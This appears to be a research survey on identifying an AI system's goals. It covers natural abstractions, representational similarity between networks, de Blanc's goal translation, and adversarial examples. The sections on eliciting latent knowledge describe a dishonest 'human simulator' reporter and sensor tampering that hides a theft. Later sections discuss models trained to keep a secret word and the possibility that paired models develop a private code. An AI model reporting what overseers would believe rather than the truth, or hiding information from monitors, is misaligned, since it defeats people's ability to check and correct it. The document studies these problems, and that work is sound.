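Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, suggests that natural abstractions are the things people care about, or the "inputs to human values". He is less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, since cultures differ. According to *Convergence of abstractions*, if a system's model of the world did represent human values accurately, someone could build a simpler optimiser that takes this representation as its target. In that plan, having the concept and aiming at it are separate steps. The theorems cover only the first and don't show which of a system's concepts its goal will use.

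The pixel game shows how far a goal can be from any natural abstraction. The grid starts in a random pattern. If each pixel is set independently, knowing one gives no information about the others, so the grid contains no meaningful natural latent. The category "top half" comes entirely from the score. Capable agents with odd goals may still need natural abstractions as tools, as the essay's defender argues, but that is a prediction about how they will model the world, not about what they will pursue.

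Many ordinary concepts also fail the redundancy condition for some choices of parts. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but one cannot tell that there are three by examining the rug alone. Likewise, neither an object's colour alone nor its shape alone is enough to tell whether it is red or round but not both. The theorem's guarantee does not cover goals about a count or a combination when the parts are the things counted or combined.

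In CoinRun, a natural latent exists but does not pick out the intended goal. Let $X_1$ be whether the coin is in view and $X_2$ whether the end wall is. In the original training levels these nearly always go together, so the agent can use either one to determine whether it has reached the end of the level. "The coin is here", "the wall is here" and "this is the end" are then practically the same natural latent. An observer and an agent who had seen only those levels could translate each other's concepts almost perfectly and still disagree about where to go when someone moved the coin.

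The theorem offers some hope to people who watch an agent for a long time. Two long batches of an agent's runs are a little like the two batches of coin flips. If each batch is enough to determine the goal, the goal is redundant across them, and any model that accounts for everything the batches have in common must determine it too. The observer doesn't need to have thought of the goal beforehand. However, a complete recording of the first batch also counts as such a model, and someone who has the recording may still not know what the agent's goal is.

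## Whether different models learn the same representations

If the natural abstractions hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and training should still organise the world in similar ways. Researchers test this by giving two networks the same items and comparing their representations, which are the lists of activations each item produces. Similarity measures compare how each network arranges the items relative to one another. They don't compare the lists number by number, because the fifth unit in one network has no particular connection with the fifth unit in the other.

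### Neighbours and layouts

Suppose that two networks each represent six items with a single number:

| | Cat | Dog | Apple | Pear | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

The usual local measure is mutual $k$-nearest neighbours. For each item $i$, list the $k$ items closest to it in each network, $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$. Then count how many items appear in both lists, divide by $k$, and average over all $n$ items:

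$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

With $k=1$, the two networks score 1, the maximum. In both, "cat" and "dog" are each other's nearest neighbours, as are "apple" and "pear", and "car" and "truck". Two unrelated networks would score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 0.2 here.

The most common global measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. First subtract each network's average, so that its numbers centre on zero. Then multiply the numbers for every pair of items to get a table of similarities, $K$ for network A and $L$ for network B. (If a network has many units, do this for each unit and add up the results.) Finally, compare the two tables:

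$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

With one number per item, CKA is the squared correlation between the two rows, about 0.26. Network A puts fruit between animals and vehicles, while network B puts vehicles between animals and fruit. That difference lowers CKA but does not change the neighbour score.

CKA can also be high when two networks' representations differ. If both networks put a thousand animals in one place and a thousand vehicles far away, their CKA will be close to 1 even if they arrange the animals quite differently. So a claim that two networks have similar representations means little without the name of the measure used.

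### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of objects on a wall.

They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, using ten nearest neighbours. Models that did well on more of 19 image classification tasks had more similar representations, while weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the image to the vision model and the caption to the language model. This is a harder test because the inputs have nothing obvious in common. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the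 other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the vision models.

The scores reached only 0.16, meaning that an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. Chance alone would produce about 0.1 matches, so the models agreed more than chance would explain but still disagreed about most neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. Some of it probably comes from what captions omit, since more detailed captions produced better agreement.

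Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training favours simple solutions. The first reason applies only to systems that do many things. They accept that a special-purpose system might do well with shortcuts, or even with representations "detached from reality". The defender of natural abstractions made the same exception.

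### What survived a better baseline

A similarity measure can score two networks above zero even when they have never seen any data and so should not look similar. Maria Brbić of the Swiss university EPFL says her team started by asking why (*Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, EPFL, 2026). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, width and depth. Even if two networks' activations are independent random numbers, their CKA is above zero, and it rises with the number of units per item. In the comparison of images and captions, some networks had eight times as many units as there were items. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to search, so the best pair is more likely to score well by luck. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so both effects can look like convergence.

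Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Doing this many times shows what scores arise by chance. If $s$ is the real score and $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A CKA of 0.5 would drop to 0.17 if $\tau$ were 0.4, and to zero if $\tau$ were 0.5.

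After this correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that measure doesn't depend on width. The models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They add that a lack of evidence for global convergence doesn't prove there is none.

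*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while the neighbour measure is local and ignores them. The paper introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap also rose with model size, even after the correction. The rise flattened when the lengths of the shared links had to match as well.

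This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it sounds. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. In the six-item example, the two trees share three of their five links, all within pairs, but the links that join animals, fruit and vehicles are all different. Some of the agreement that You and colleagues found must therefore be neighbour agreement counted again, which may partly explain why their measure and the neighbour measure have a rank correlation of 0.97.

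Neighbour agreement also depends on the number of items in the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that when the collection grows from 1,024 items to millions, image and text models agree less on a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer. That seems right, since a sparrow's ten nearest neighbours might be any birds among 1,024 items but could all be sparrows among millions. Agreement on the nearest 1% of items stayed stable as the collection grew. The representations of image and text models apparently match on broad groups and much less on fine distinctions within them.

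### Comparing models with people

Networks could share concepts that no person has, so naming a network's goal requires comparing its concepts with people's. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models, with up to 72 billion parameters, against human judgments from classic psychology experiments. Those judgments covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds.

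A standard clustering algorithm sorted each model's representations into as many groups as people had used. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the models scored about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an old model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and methods from before modern language models did about as well as current models. Rough agreement with human categories therefore doesn't require a very capable model, and greater capability doesn't seem to improve the match.

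The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether a model's representation of "bird" was closer to its representation of "robin" than to that of "penguin". The rank correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality.

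This suggests that models and people organise the inside of a category differently, but the test can't establish that. A model might represent typicality by something other than closeness to the category's name, just as Othello-GPT represented the board in a form that the first linear probes missed. Models and people could also disagree about how typical a penguin is and still agree that it's a bird. Disagreement about typicality matters more for items at the edge of a category, such as a band-aid considered as clothing.

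Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress information more efficiently than people do. But their score rewards groups whose members have similar representations, and the clustering algorithm looks for such groups. Human categories were not chosen that way, so this result is weak evidence about how people think.

Researchers can use colour to compare dimensions as well as groups. Huh and colleagues placed 20 colours in three dimensions, using the distances between a language model's representations of the colour words. The result roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. They got a similar arrangement from photographs alone, using how often colours appear near each other. But colour is a favourable case, because people already know which dimensions to look for.

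### Shared human data

Networks may agree with each other, and with people, because they learn from data that people produced. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that increasing the overlap between two models' training data generally raised their CKA when the amount of data, the task and the design were held fixed. People also decide which networks to build. Huh and colleagues admit that researchers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

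The comparison of image and language models partly answers this, since pictures and sentences are very different data. But people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, and cameras record three colour channels because human eyes have three types of colour receptor.

Scientific models are a better test, because many of them learn from simulated atoms. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that read molecules as text strings had similar representations to models that received the positions of atoms in space. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled that of the best model. The paper mainly used a neighbour-based measure, of a type that survived the EPFL correction. But training data influenced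 similarity more than model design did, and many of the models had trained on the same datasets.

Some similarity between models doesn't come from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found that untrained language models were more similar to each other than trained ones were, with an average CKA of 0.86 against 0.61. These CKA scores lack the EPFL correction, but the neighbour measure showed the same pattern. Two untrained networks can have similar activations because they receive the same sentence. Comparing against shuffled data doesn't correct for this similarity, because it appears in the real comparison but not in the shuffled one.

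A fair test would make networks more capable while keeping their training data entirely separate. They should still become more alike if the world is responsible for the convergence, but not if shared data is. Two halves of Wikipedia wouldn't be separate enough, because their authors share most of their concepts. At least one network would have to learn from something that people neither selected nor described, such as its own exploration of a simulated world, preferably through sensors unlike human eyes. The comparison would also need untrained networks as a baseline. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that completely independent training data is unattainable at the scale of today's large models, and that separating the effect of shared data from that of a shared world remains an open question.

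If models agree because they were trained on shared data, there is little reason to expect a system that learns by playing against itself to share our concepts. The cause of the agreement may not matter much for naming a language model's goal, since a model that learns from human writing will pick up many human concepts whatever the cause.

### Using the same representation differently

Two systems with identical representations can still apply a concept differently. Suppose two agents represent the six items exactly as network A does, and training rewarded both for approaching cars and trucks and avoiding cats and dogs. An agent can do this perfectly by approaching everything whose number is above some cut-off between 1 and 10. If one agent's cut-off is 3 and the other's is 8, the first will approach apples and pears and the second will avoid them. The agents have different goals even though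 their representations score 1 on both similarity measures.

So evidence of convergence is more useful against the worry that people lack a network's concepts than against the worry that people and networks divide things differently. If a network groups cars with trucks, people probably have a concept close to the one it uses, but the grouping doesn't show where the network's concept ends. Landau and Keren likewise suggest that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may require examining how systems use their representations in tasks.

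Usama and Chang compared the representations and answers of 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Representations were more similar between models that gave different answers (CKA of 0.95) than between models that gave the same answer (0.91). They were also more similar on problems that most models got wrong than on problems that most got right, except in mathematics. The missing correction makes the exact values doubtful, but the results don't support the idea that similar representations lead to similar answers.

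Similarity scores, like the error limits on natural latents, are averages, so they can hide large disagreements about a few items. If two networks agree perfectly on 1,024 items, moving one item somewhere completely different in one network lowers the neighbour score by only about 0.003.

On unfamiliar cases, a high similarity score can be a bad sign. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave molecules unlike anything in the training data to models trained on materials, nearly all the models produced representations with little information. Neighbour agreement fell, but global similarity was higher than on familiar materials because the models all failed to tell the molecules apart. Models that are almost identical can also diverge on unfamiliar cases. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) reports that language models differing only in their random starting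 point grew more similar in their predictions for frequent words, but their predictions for some other words could be further apart at the end of training than at the start.

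## Translating between a system's model of the world and ours

A high similarity score shows that two models of the world arrange things alike, but restating one system's goal in another's terms requires a translation. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) tries to build such a translation for an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. The agent's old goal may then make no sense. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, the new model may not contain atoms.

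De Blanc tries to translate the goal rather than define it over sensor readings. Sensor readings would avoid the problem, since they stay the same whichever model the agent uses. But the builders wanted a warm room, and an agent whose goal depends only on the thermometer reading could warm the thermometer instead.

### A corridor with one square too few

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five squares.

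Let $T_0^x$ be a table of where action $x$ leads from each square in the old model, and $A_0$ a table of what the agent sees there. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ are the same tables for the new model. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new squares to old ones and a map $\psi$ from old squares to new ones, both of which can divide a square's probability among several others. The maps should satisfy

$$T_1^x \approx \psi\, T_0^x\, \phi, \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\, \phi$$

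and the same with the two models swapped. The first condition means that the agent can translate its position into the old model, predict the result of a step there, translate back, and get nearly the prediction that the new model gives. A computer search adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible. The old goal $U_0$ then becomes $U_0 \circ \phi$, so each new square gets the value of the old square it maps to.

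This is the best map from ten runs of the search, with the values it gives to de Blanc's goal and to another goal, being in the left half of the corridor:

| New square | Old square | Value for "right end" | Value for "left half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent with de Blanc's goal walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. But the old goal could also have meant "three steps from the left end", which is the fourth square and no longer the end. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old model, so nothing in the goal distinguished them. The method favours the end because it is designed to match what the agent sees.

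The middle square has no good counterpart in the old model. If a map sends it to old square 2, the mirror image of that map sends it to old square 3 and fits equally well. An agent that wants to be in the left half therefore values the middle square at about 0.5, and is indifferent between standing there and tossing a coin to decide which half it ends up in. That value is a compromise between the two translations, and nothing in the original goal supports it.

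De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. The search sometimes got stuck on worse maps, and it would be far too slow for large models. The method also needs both models written out as tables with the same actions and sensors, which nobody has for a large neural network.

### What a goal points to

People's goals also depend on their models of the world. Someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't just want to see the friend smile, because the smile could be fake. Happiness is a latent variable in that person's model. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that most of what people value is latent in this way. People can even value the happiness of strangers they will never hear about.

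The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in someone's own model. Those latent variables may not correspond to anything. A person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, but an assistant with a better model of the world can't find any. If the assistant adopts the person's model, it will make bad predictions, but if it keeps its own, the goal may be undefined. The essay gives trees as a more hopeful example. They form a repeating pattern, so even an alien would probably notice that it could learn something about other trees by examining one.

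The same problem arises when people try to identify a machine's goal, except that the latent variables are now in the machine's model. Some of those variables might, like ghosts, refer to nothing real, but that alone wouldn't make the goal impossible to name. We can describe what a believer in ghosts wants, and predict where they will leave food for the ghosts, because we have the concept of a ghost.

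The essay also points out that behaviour can't show how much an agent cares about things it can't affect. This is harmless for predicting what a system will do now, but it matters if someone later gives the system more control over its surroundings.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a system to report what it knows. They imagine a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. Given camera footage and a proposed series of actions, a trained model predicts what the camera will show next. The building then carries out whichever actions lead to footage that people like. But actions that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera can also produce footage of a diamond on its pedestal.

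To predict that footage correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The developers train the reporter on cases where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases where they can't.

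Two quite different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator works out what the predictor's variables imply about the diamond and reports that. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and reports that instead. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they answer as follows:

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
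|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| An obvious theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft behind a tampered camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, so both reporters score perfectly. Adding cases like the third would make things worse if people labelled them from the footage, because their wrong answers would favour the human simulator.

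Better data only partly solves the problem. Suppose someone operates the building, secretly exploits one of a hundred flaws in the camera, and labels the result. An observer might not think of that flaw, so a reporter that copies the observer would score worse. But a reporter could instead simulate a more careful person who checks for all hundred flaws. That reporter would pass but still miss tampering that relies on physics no person understands. Developers might then try to teach people the predictor's own model. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond", and people who learned it would still need a translation before they could answer the question.

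### Why the honest reporter may be longer

It seems natural to favour the simpler reporter. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think about the world, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. In terms of program length, roughly

$$\begin{aligned} \text{simulator} &\approx \text{human model} + \text{method of inference} \\ \text{translator} &\approx \text{definitions of human concepts in the predictor's variables} \end{aligned}$$

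Only the translator's length depends on the predictor. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, a short program can find the diamond by checking each point. But if the question is how many people are in the room, and the predictor represents only molecules, or atoms, or quantum fields, each further layer between its variables and "person" can make the translator longer. If the simulator took ten million bits and the translator took two million per layer, the translator would be shorter with four layers and longer with six. With six, a penalty on length would select the simulator, which is the dishonest reporter.

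Christiano and colleagues say that the physics example isn't particularly realistic, and that it can't go on forever because the world has finite complexity. They worry more about messy mismatches, where a network's internal workings don't resemble anything a person would call an abstraction. Because they reject a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, their results don't show that training usually produces human simulators, or that honest reporters are usually longer.

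Other penalties have similar weaknesses. A limit on computing time should favour the translator, because it can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues find this more promising, but it fails if simulating a person's reasoning takes little enough computation. Another penalty applies to reporters that would work with many different predictors, since a real translator depends on the details of one. A human simulator can avoid this penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers if it is the wrong one. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the translator distinguishes between situations that look the same on camera. A reporter can earn that reward by answering partly at random.

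### Asking for the goal

The diamond is a human concept, so the direct translator only has to find it among the predictor's variables. Naming an unfamiliar goal instead requires restating one of the system's variables in human concepts, and there may be no accurate way to do this.

De Blanc's corridor shows how translation can make nearly opposite goals look alike, although he doesn't use it this way. Suppose the corridor has five squares, but a person thinks it has four. A machine with the correct model has the goal of standing in the middle square. De Blanc's map $\psi$ translates this goal into values of 0, 0.27, 0.28 and 0 for the person's four squares. A second machine has nearly the opposite goal, which values the second and fourth squares equally and the middle one not at all. Its goal becomes 0, 0.72, 0.72 and 0. The two translations are almost the same apart from their scale, which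 doesn't affect what a machine chooses, so the person would say that both machines value the inner squares.

A human simulator would cause a different problem. Suppose developers train a reporter to answer questions about goals, using systems whose goals they already know. If the reporter learns to report what an observer would conclude, it will say that the original CoinRun agent wants the coin, because anyone who watched only the training levels would think so. Its answers would come from the same incomplete list of hypotheses that people started with.

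An honest reporter might make naming the goal less important. People could ask whether a plan will keep the diamond in place and whether it will hurt anyone, and reject the plan if either answer is bad. Christiano and colleagues suggest that straightforward questions like these may be enough to use an AI system safely. This seems a reasonable hope when people can check each plan before the system acts, but the answers won't let them predict what the system will try next. Christiano and colleagues also note that if an agent's goal is simple only in terms of its own model of the world, even people who have that model may not be able to tell whether the agent's plans are dangerous.

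Behaviour can reveal a system's model of the world if we know its goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep doing nearly as well as possible when their environment changes. Under certain conditions, these agents' choices determine an approximate model of cause and effect in the parts of the environment that matter to the goal. For example, if we know that an agent wants patients to recover, its choice between two treatments shows which one it thinks works better. If we don't know the goal, the same choice could also come from an agent that wants patients to die and thinks the chosen treatment works worse.

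### What later work has found

Friedl and colleagues formalise the argument about the two reporters as theorems. If the person grading the answers makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every agent that earns the best possible score in all situations will copy those mistakes. If the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that copies the grader. The second result rests on the same assumption as their lemma about ambiguous goals. These results don't rule out honest agents, because a method that looks inside the network could favour them.

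*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with a range of evaluators, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This encourages the model to represent the difference between a weak evaluator and a strong one. Whether the method works still depends on how the model generalises beyond the best evaluator it trained with.

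In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study the mathematics of translation from the human side, trying to infer people's values from feedback that may rest on false beliefs. In an earlier experiment, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved because they thought it was holding a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew about this false belief could count the approval as approval of holding the ball.

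In their model, feedback is a weighted sum,

$$G = \sum_i b_i r_i$$

where $b_i$ is how strongly the person believes feature $i$ is present and $r_i$ is how much they value it. Suppose that the features are "holding the ball" and "hand near the ball", and the person always believes that both are present or neither is. The feedback then reveals only $r_1 + r_2$. A total of 10 could mean that they care only about holding the ball, or only about the hand being near it. The ambiguity disappears if their beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that is possible in the environment.

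Developers don't know the full list of human features either. Lang and Forré show that a different list can be enough if each human feature is a weighted sum of the features on it, and these sums agree with what people believe about each observation. They suggest looking for such a list inside large trained models, but leave the experiments to others. The weighted-sum condition is hard to meet, as the failed linear probes for "black" in Othello-GPT showed.

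In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples to train language models as translators that answer questions about another model's activations. They tested these oracles on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the network. Neither the prompts nor the models' replies revealed the word, so an oracle that only simulated a human reader could not have done this reliably. The result is encouraging, though the oracle still failed most of the time. The secrets were words like "gold" and "moon", so the test can't show how an oracle would handle a goal that has no name.

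Training an activation oracle more on the model under study doesn't always improve it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on activations from secret-keeping models can develop blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's confidence may not reveal these blind spots. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites evidence that language models' written confidence barely predicts whether their answers are right, even when their activations contain that information.

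In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a method that needs no human answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Since nobody grades the descriptions, there is no grader to imitate. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* says that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstructions improve. But the reconstruction score doesn't by itself require words to keep their usual meanings, so the two models could in principle develop a private code.

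The score is useful for finding unfamiliar goals because it measures how much the description leaves out. If a network's activations are consistently hard to rebuild from the description when it chooses what to do, the description may be missing something that matters to the network's goal. English may have no words for it, or the first model may have left it out.

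## Unnamed features found in image and language models

To tell whether a description of a network omits something because no words exist for it, researchers need separate evidence that the missing part exists and that the network uses it. They have gathered some by training image classifiers on patterns that people can't see and measuring how much the classifiers learned.

### Training on labels that look wrong

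An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the networks are responding to real patterns that people don't see but that are found with cats or dogs in ordinary photographs. Researchers had tended to treat the errors as quirks of the networks.

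They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, altered the photograph slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that clearly showed a dog might now be labeled "cat". Then they trained a new network only on these altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. They did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger collection.

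| Training photographs | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Correct on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get about 10% right on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the visible content of a photograph gives almost no information about its label, so the new network must have learned mainly from the faint alterations. The result with a fixed rule is stronger evidence of this. If the rule changes the label of every dog to "cat", a network that relies on visible shapes will learn to label dogs as cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong, but the new network got 43.7% right.

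Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary makes the worst small change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

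A made-up example shows how a pattern can be reliable, invisible and fragile. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, and that a thousand pixels are each 0.01 brighter than average in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs, with random variation of about 0.1 per pixel. Nobody could see such a small shift under ten times as much noise. But over a thousand pixels the shifts add up to 10, while the noise adds up to only about $0.1\sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$, so the sign of the total identifies the animal about 99.9% of the time. An adversary who darkens each of those pixels by 0.02 in a photograph of a cat changes the total from about 10 to about -10, which indicates a dog, and the photograph looks the same.

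People have no concept for a pattern like this, and correcting their guesses probably wouldn't teach them one, because they can't see the difference. The made-up pattern can still be described in one sentence, but the experiment doesn't show whether the patterns in real photographs can be described as briefly.

Different networks seem to pick up many of the same patterns, even though these patterns don't match human concepts. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs. The designs that learned most from them were also most often fooled by adversarial examples made for the original classifier.

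### In the photographs or in the network

The philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts these results but thinks that some of the patterns could be artefacts, a third option besides "real pattern" and "noise". Artefacts are regular, repeatable products of the way an instrument interacts with the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch. A listener who doesn't know why will think the horn changed its note, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the train's speed. An artefact can therefore be predictive and still mislead, so the second network's accuracy can't show that the patterns belong to cats and dogs.

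Buckner suggests training many kinds of network on the same data, since a pattern that appears with only one method is more likely to be an artefact. The five designs are a start, but they all learned from labelled photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises this point about the original experiment, whose features came from networks trained on labels. Critics also noted that the second network might just be copying the first, which had determined the alterations. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that only the invisible patterns could have carried anything from the first network to the second. That seems right, though it leaves open where the patterns came from.

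Some independent evidence suggests that networks rely on fine detail. Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University filtered high-frequency information (rapid variation from pixel to pixel) out of images and found that networks performed worse, according to Communications of the ACM.

A newer explanation may not need unfamiliar patterns at all. Superposition is a way for a network to represent more features than it has units, by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. In ordinary use only a few features are active at once and the overlaps do little harm. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an adversary can make the overlaps add up. If feature $i$ overlaps with the "cat" direction by $\epsilon_i$ and the adversary activates it by $\delta_i$, the false signal for "cat" is

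$$\sum_i \delta_i\, \epsilon_i$$

Together, 200 features with overlaps of 0.05 and activations of 0.1 contribute 1, which could be as strong as the signal from a real cat. Each activation is tiny, and none of the features needs to have anything to do with cats.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and might be the main one. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found that superposition is enough to produce the vulnerability in synthetic settings.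 Models trained on similar data also developed similar overlaps between features, which would explain why an attack on one network often works on another.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered photographs in the 2019 experiment contain interfering mixtures of useful features. If so, the second network still learned something that predicts the class of ordinary photographs, but the features in those mixtures could all be familiar textures and shapes. The network's concept of "cat" would then differ from ours because it would respond both to cats and to any combination of other features that sufficiently activates the cat direction. This explanation has not been shown to hold for the 2019 experiment, but the possibility is a good reason not to count every invisible pattern as a new concept.

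### Classifiers that look several times

Design and training affect which patterns a network uses, so changing them might bring its concepts closer to human ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* by imitating human vision. People see an object at many distances and degrees of blur, and their eyes never stop moving. The classifier therefore receives each photograph at four resolutions at once, from 32 pixels across down to 4, with added noise and jitter. It also combines predictions from its intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the final output from "dog" to "car" often leaves those layers still responding to a dog.

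Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their image classifier was about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10, and 48% on the harder CIFAR-100, against a standard set of attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. When the researchers altered images to change the classifier's answer, the alterations tended to make sense to people.

A stronger attack removed most of that robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier from its published code and cut its accuracy under attack from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures were corrected after Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the first version of the attack could exceed the limit on pixel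 changes by up to 20 times. Fort also gives a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the classifier.

The remaining errors sometimes look sensible. Fort showed a lecture audience two photographs that had fooled the classifier and a short list of classes. The audience mostly agreed with the classifier that a house was a road and that the sea was a mountain, but there were only two photographs, and a short list makes agreement easier. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the alterations their own attack produced were easy to interpret, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, while others did not seem to be.

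This classifier's concepts also divide things differently from human ones. Its design appears to move some of the boundaries towards ours, but its accuracy under attack is only 11%, so a search can still find a disagreement near most photographs. Zhang and colleagues warn that alterations people can interpret are not a reliable sign of robustness. Similarly, a few errors that people share don't show that the classifier draws its boundaries where people do.

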